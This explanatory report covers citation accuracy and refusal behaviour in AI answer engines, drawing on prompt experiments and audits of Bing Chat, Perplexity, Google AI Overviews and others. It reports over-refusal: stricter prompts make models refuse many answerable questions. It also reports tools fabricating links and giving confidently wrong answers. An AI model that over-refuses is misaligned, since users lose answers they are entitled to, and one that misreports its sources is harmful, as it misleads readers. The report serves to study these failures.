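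Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the downside varied by collection. The next table shows three prompts with increasingly strict instructions about refusing. The search components stay the same within each collection.

| Collection | Prompt | Correct answers to answerable questions | Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Default | 88.0% | 53.2% |
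| TriviaQA | Stricter | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| TriviaQA | Strictest | 74.8% | 83.0% |
| MuSiQue | Default | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| MuSiQue | Stricter | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| MuSiQue | Strictest | 16.0% | 88.0% |

On TriviaQA, the stricter prompt improved refusals by 31 points without reducing correct answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, the same prompt reduced correct answers by 5 points, and the strictest prompt reduced them by two thirds.

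Thakur and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried the documents-only prompt from *RefusalBench* on part of DeclineCraft, with one passage per question. Across nine configurations, the models refused 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed the models' own knowledge, they refused only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. The passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of the answerable cases, so many of the extra refusals were correct under the documents-only rule. Readers would still have missed answers that a better search could have supported.

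## What audits of public answer engines find

In these experiments, researchers chose the documents or the search system that supplied them. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial answer engine, because they cannot see everything it retrieved or how its makers trained it. They can only choose questions, save the answers, open the cited pages and have people or models judge whether the pages support the answers. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, call their version of this approach observational.

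### Four search engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four engines on 1,450 questions each in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers against the cited pages.

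The audit calculated citation recall without sentences that make no claim about the outside world, such as questions to the user. For citation precision, it used the strict rule on partial support that Gao and colleagues later described but did not automate.

| Engine | Declined to answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | under 0.5% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
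| NeevaAI | 22.7% | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | under 0.5% | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | under 0.5% | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Recall averaged 51.5% and precision averaged 74.5%. YouChat left most statements uncited, which greatly lowered the average recall. The other three engines averaged 65.0% recall.

NeevaAI's recall covers only the 77.3% of questions it answered. If it had answered the rest, its recall could have been from about 52% to 75%, depending on how well it cited on those questions. Bing Chat's and Perplexity's recall both fall within that range, so the audit cannot rank NeevaAI against either. Liu and colleagues warn that different refusal rates make the engines hard to compare, although they saw no sign that engines that refused more scored better.

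Recall also depended on the questions, averaging 63.4% on Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions, which rarely have a direct answer online. Refusing the essay questions would therefore have raised an engine's recall.

Annotators rated the least precise engine most helpful and the most precise engine least helpful. The correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96, though this is based on only four engines. Bing Chat often copied from its sources, which raises precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Its sources supported the statements, but they did not answer the question.

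### Finding the source of a news excerpt

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify articles from excerpts. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among its first three results.

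The tools tested got more than 60% of the queries wrong, according to the news report *AI search engines cite incorrect sources at an alarming 60% rate*. Some tools made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. The others were more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge their limits.

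The 60% figure comes from a test of whether the tools could identify the source of a quotation. It is sometimes misquoted as the rate at which AI search cites wrong sources. An ordinary answer needs pages that support its claims, and many pages may support the same claim.

The test also does not show whether Copilot was right to decline, because an outsider cannot tell whether it had retrieved the article. Under the documents-only rule, declining was an over-refusal if it had and correct if it had not. Some of the publishers block the tools' crawlers, so Copilot may not have had access.

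### Salesforce's citation measures

Salesforce's audit began as a usability study with Pennsylvania State University. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) studied how people used You Chat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The participants, who included experts in medicine and meteorology, identified 16 common failures. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned these into eight automatic measures and tested nine product configurations on 303 questions. Its results are as of August 2025.

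For each answer, DeepTRACE builds two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. In the first, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the second, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Two of the measures are then

$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} S_{ij}}.
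$$

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of them to a source that supports the statement, and the tables contain ten supporting statement-source pairs in total. Accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. A third measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, even counting sources the answer doesn't cite.

Thoroughness, unlike citation recall, is the share of supporting pages that an answer cites. If five listed pages support a statement and the answer cites one, thoroughness is 1/5, even though one good source is enough for a reader to check the statement. Two pages that support a statement only in combination earn no credit on any of these measures.

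| Product and mode | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

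The worst of these numbers are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which 58%, or three to four, were accurate. But if 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, only one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Most of the accurate citations would then have to be for statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, which are typically introductions and conclusions without factual content. It is also odd that the paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%, and that GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three measures.

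The study also relied on a language model for about 80,000 support judgments, and on a sample of 100, the model's judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones. Over half of the questions were leading debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The study's definitions are useful, but its results are weak evidence of how often any one product fails.

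### Audits from 2026

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the generated summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. The study ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into about 98,000 claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and classified 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on the rest of the unsupported claims.

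The true rate could be lower, because the researchers did not check cited social media posts or videos. If those posts and videos supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather readings and similar figures had also often changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages.

The rate of unsupported claims could also be higher. Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model labelled 85% of all claims clearly supported, but only 20 of the checked verdicts had that label, and one of those 20 overstated the support. If one in 20 such claims had no support, the overall rate would be about 15%.

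The 2026 audit compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim next to the wrong link could still pass. The 2023 audit used a stricter rule, scored whole sentences rather than individual claims, and tested different products. Answer engines have probably improved somewhat, but because of these differences, the fall in unsupported statements from 48.5% in 2023 to 11.0% in 2026 doesn't show by how much.

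The results of a second test of AI Overviews seem far worse. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes the test, in which the AI company Oumi studied 4,326 searches. Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, with Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* quotes a New York Times report that more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not completely support them, and that this was more common with Gemini 3. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

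The two results are compatible because Oumi's figure counts whole answers. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* describes a similar gap in a 2025 Stanford-led study, where about 30% of statements and nearly half of full responses from GPT-4o with web search were not fully supported.

Oumi's result also shows that truth and support can move in opposite directions, since the newer model was right more often but its answers were harder to check. Neither audit covers the current product, because Google has changed the model since. It announced a Gemini 4 update to Search in November 2026.

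Evidence on other products is thinner. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), a blog post, summarises a Haus Research check of 1,826 Perplexity citations for facts about 210 technology companies. It reports that 34.7% of the citations led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. The combined figure is hard to interpret because a page that blocks an auditor's software may still open for a reader.

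The same post describes a second audit, which found that three linked websites with 215,128 machine-generated "best software" pages had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. An answer that accurately repeats such a page would get a perfect citation score.

Results for deep research tools, which write long reports after many searches, depend heavily on the benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's tool to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

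### How Google describes its links

Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a guide for website owners, in November 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes Google's account of how these features produce responses. Google first checks that the ranked search results are relevant and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches. It then writes a response from the results and links to pages that support the information, a step Google calls corroboration. The guide also describes the checks Google applies before showing a response and its ongoing evaluation, but these descriptions do not establish how often responses contain errors.

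A page that corroborates an answer should support it, but the model may not have used that page to write the answer. Google also says that it balances relevance and quality against clear layout and source diversity when choosing which links to display. The model may therefore have read a supporting page that the reader never sees. An outside auditor would count a claim that rests only on that page as unsupported, which is fair to the reader but could make the model look less grounded than it was.

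The guide's display options are link icons, grouped source cards and carousels with site names and article titles. They don't include a numerical support score, which could help readers decide which claims to check. Such a score would be only as reliable as its judge, and readers would need to know what it counted.

Google also decides when to show an overview. In a 2025 document, it says that overviews are designed to appear where it has high confidence in their quality, and that it limits them in "data voids", where the web has little good information. It had already restricted them in 2024, after a run of widely shared errors. Google (2024) said then that overviews were about as accurate in its tests as featured snippets, the extracts it shows above some results. This comparison does not cover how well the links support the text.

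Withholding an overview is like refusing to answer, except that the user still gets the ordinary search results. The 11.0% in the 2026 audit covers only the 13.7% of searches that produced an overview. Google may be withholding overviews where its citations would be worst, as a model trained to refuse might. Across 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them (correlation 0.31, p = 0.19). This is only weak evidence that Google isn't doing so, because topics differ in many other ways. Many searches probably lacked an overview for reasons unrelated to the quality of the available sources, since overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the others.

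### Why product comparisons cannot isolate refusal training

Answer engines differ in their search index, model, instructions and page design, and any of these can change both refusals and citations. NeevaAI often declined because its answers appeared within an ordinary results page, where it could leave the answer out, while Bing Chat had to reply to nearly everything because it was a chatbot. The difference in their refusal rates is therefore not evidence of how their makers trained them.

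DeepTRACE found that GPT-5 left far fewer relevant statements unsupported in deep research mode than in web search mode, though the exact figures may be unreliable. The gap could come from more searching, longer answers or different instructions, without any change in refusal training.

Auditors could remove some of the selection effect by comparing engines only on the questions that all of them answered. However, NeevaAI and Perplexity would still be using different documents to answer those questions.

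Researchers with access to a system's intermediate steps can also find where each unsupported claim or wrong citation first appears. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for deep research systems by examining one component at a time. It also tests Nvidia's AI-Q after adding an instruction not to use information without citations. A comparable test of refusal training would need two versions of a product that differ only in that training, given the same questions and retrieved documents. Usually only the company that makes the product can run this test.
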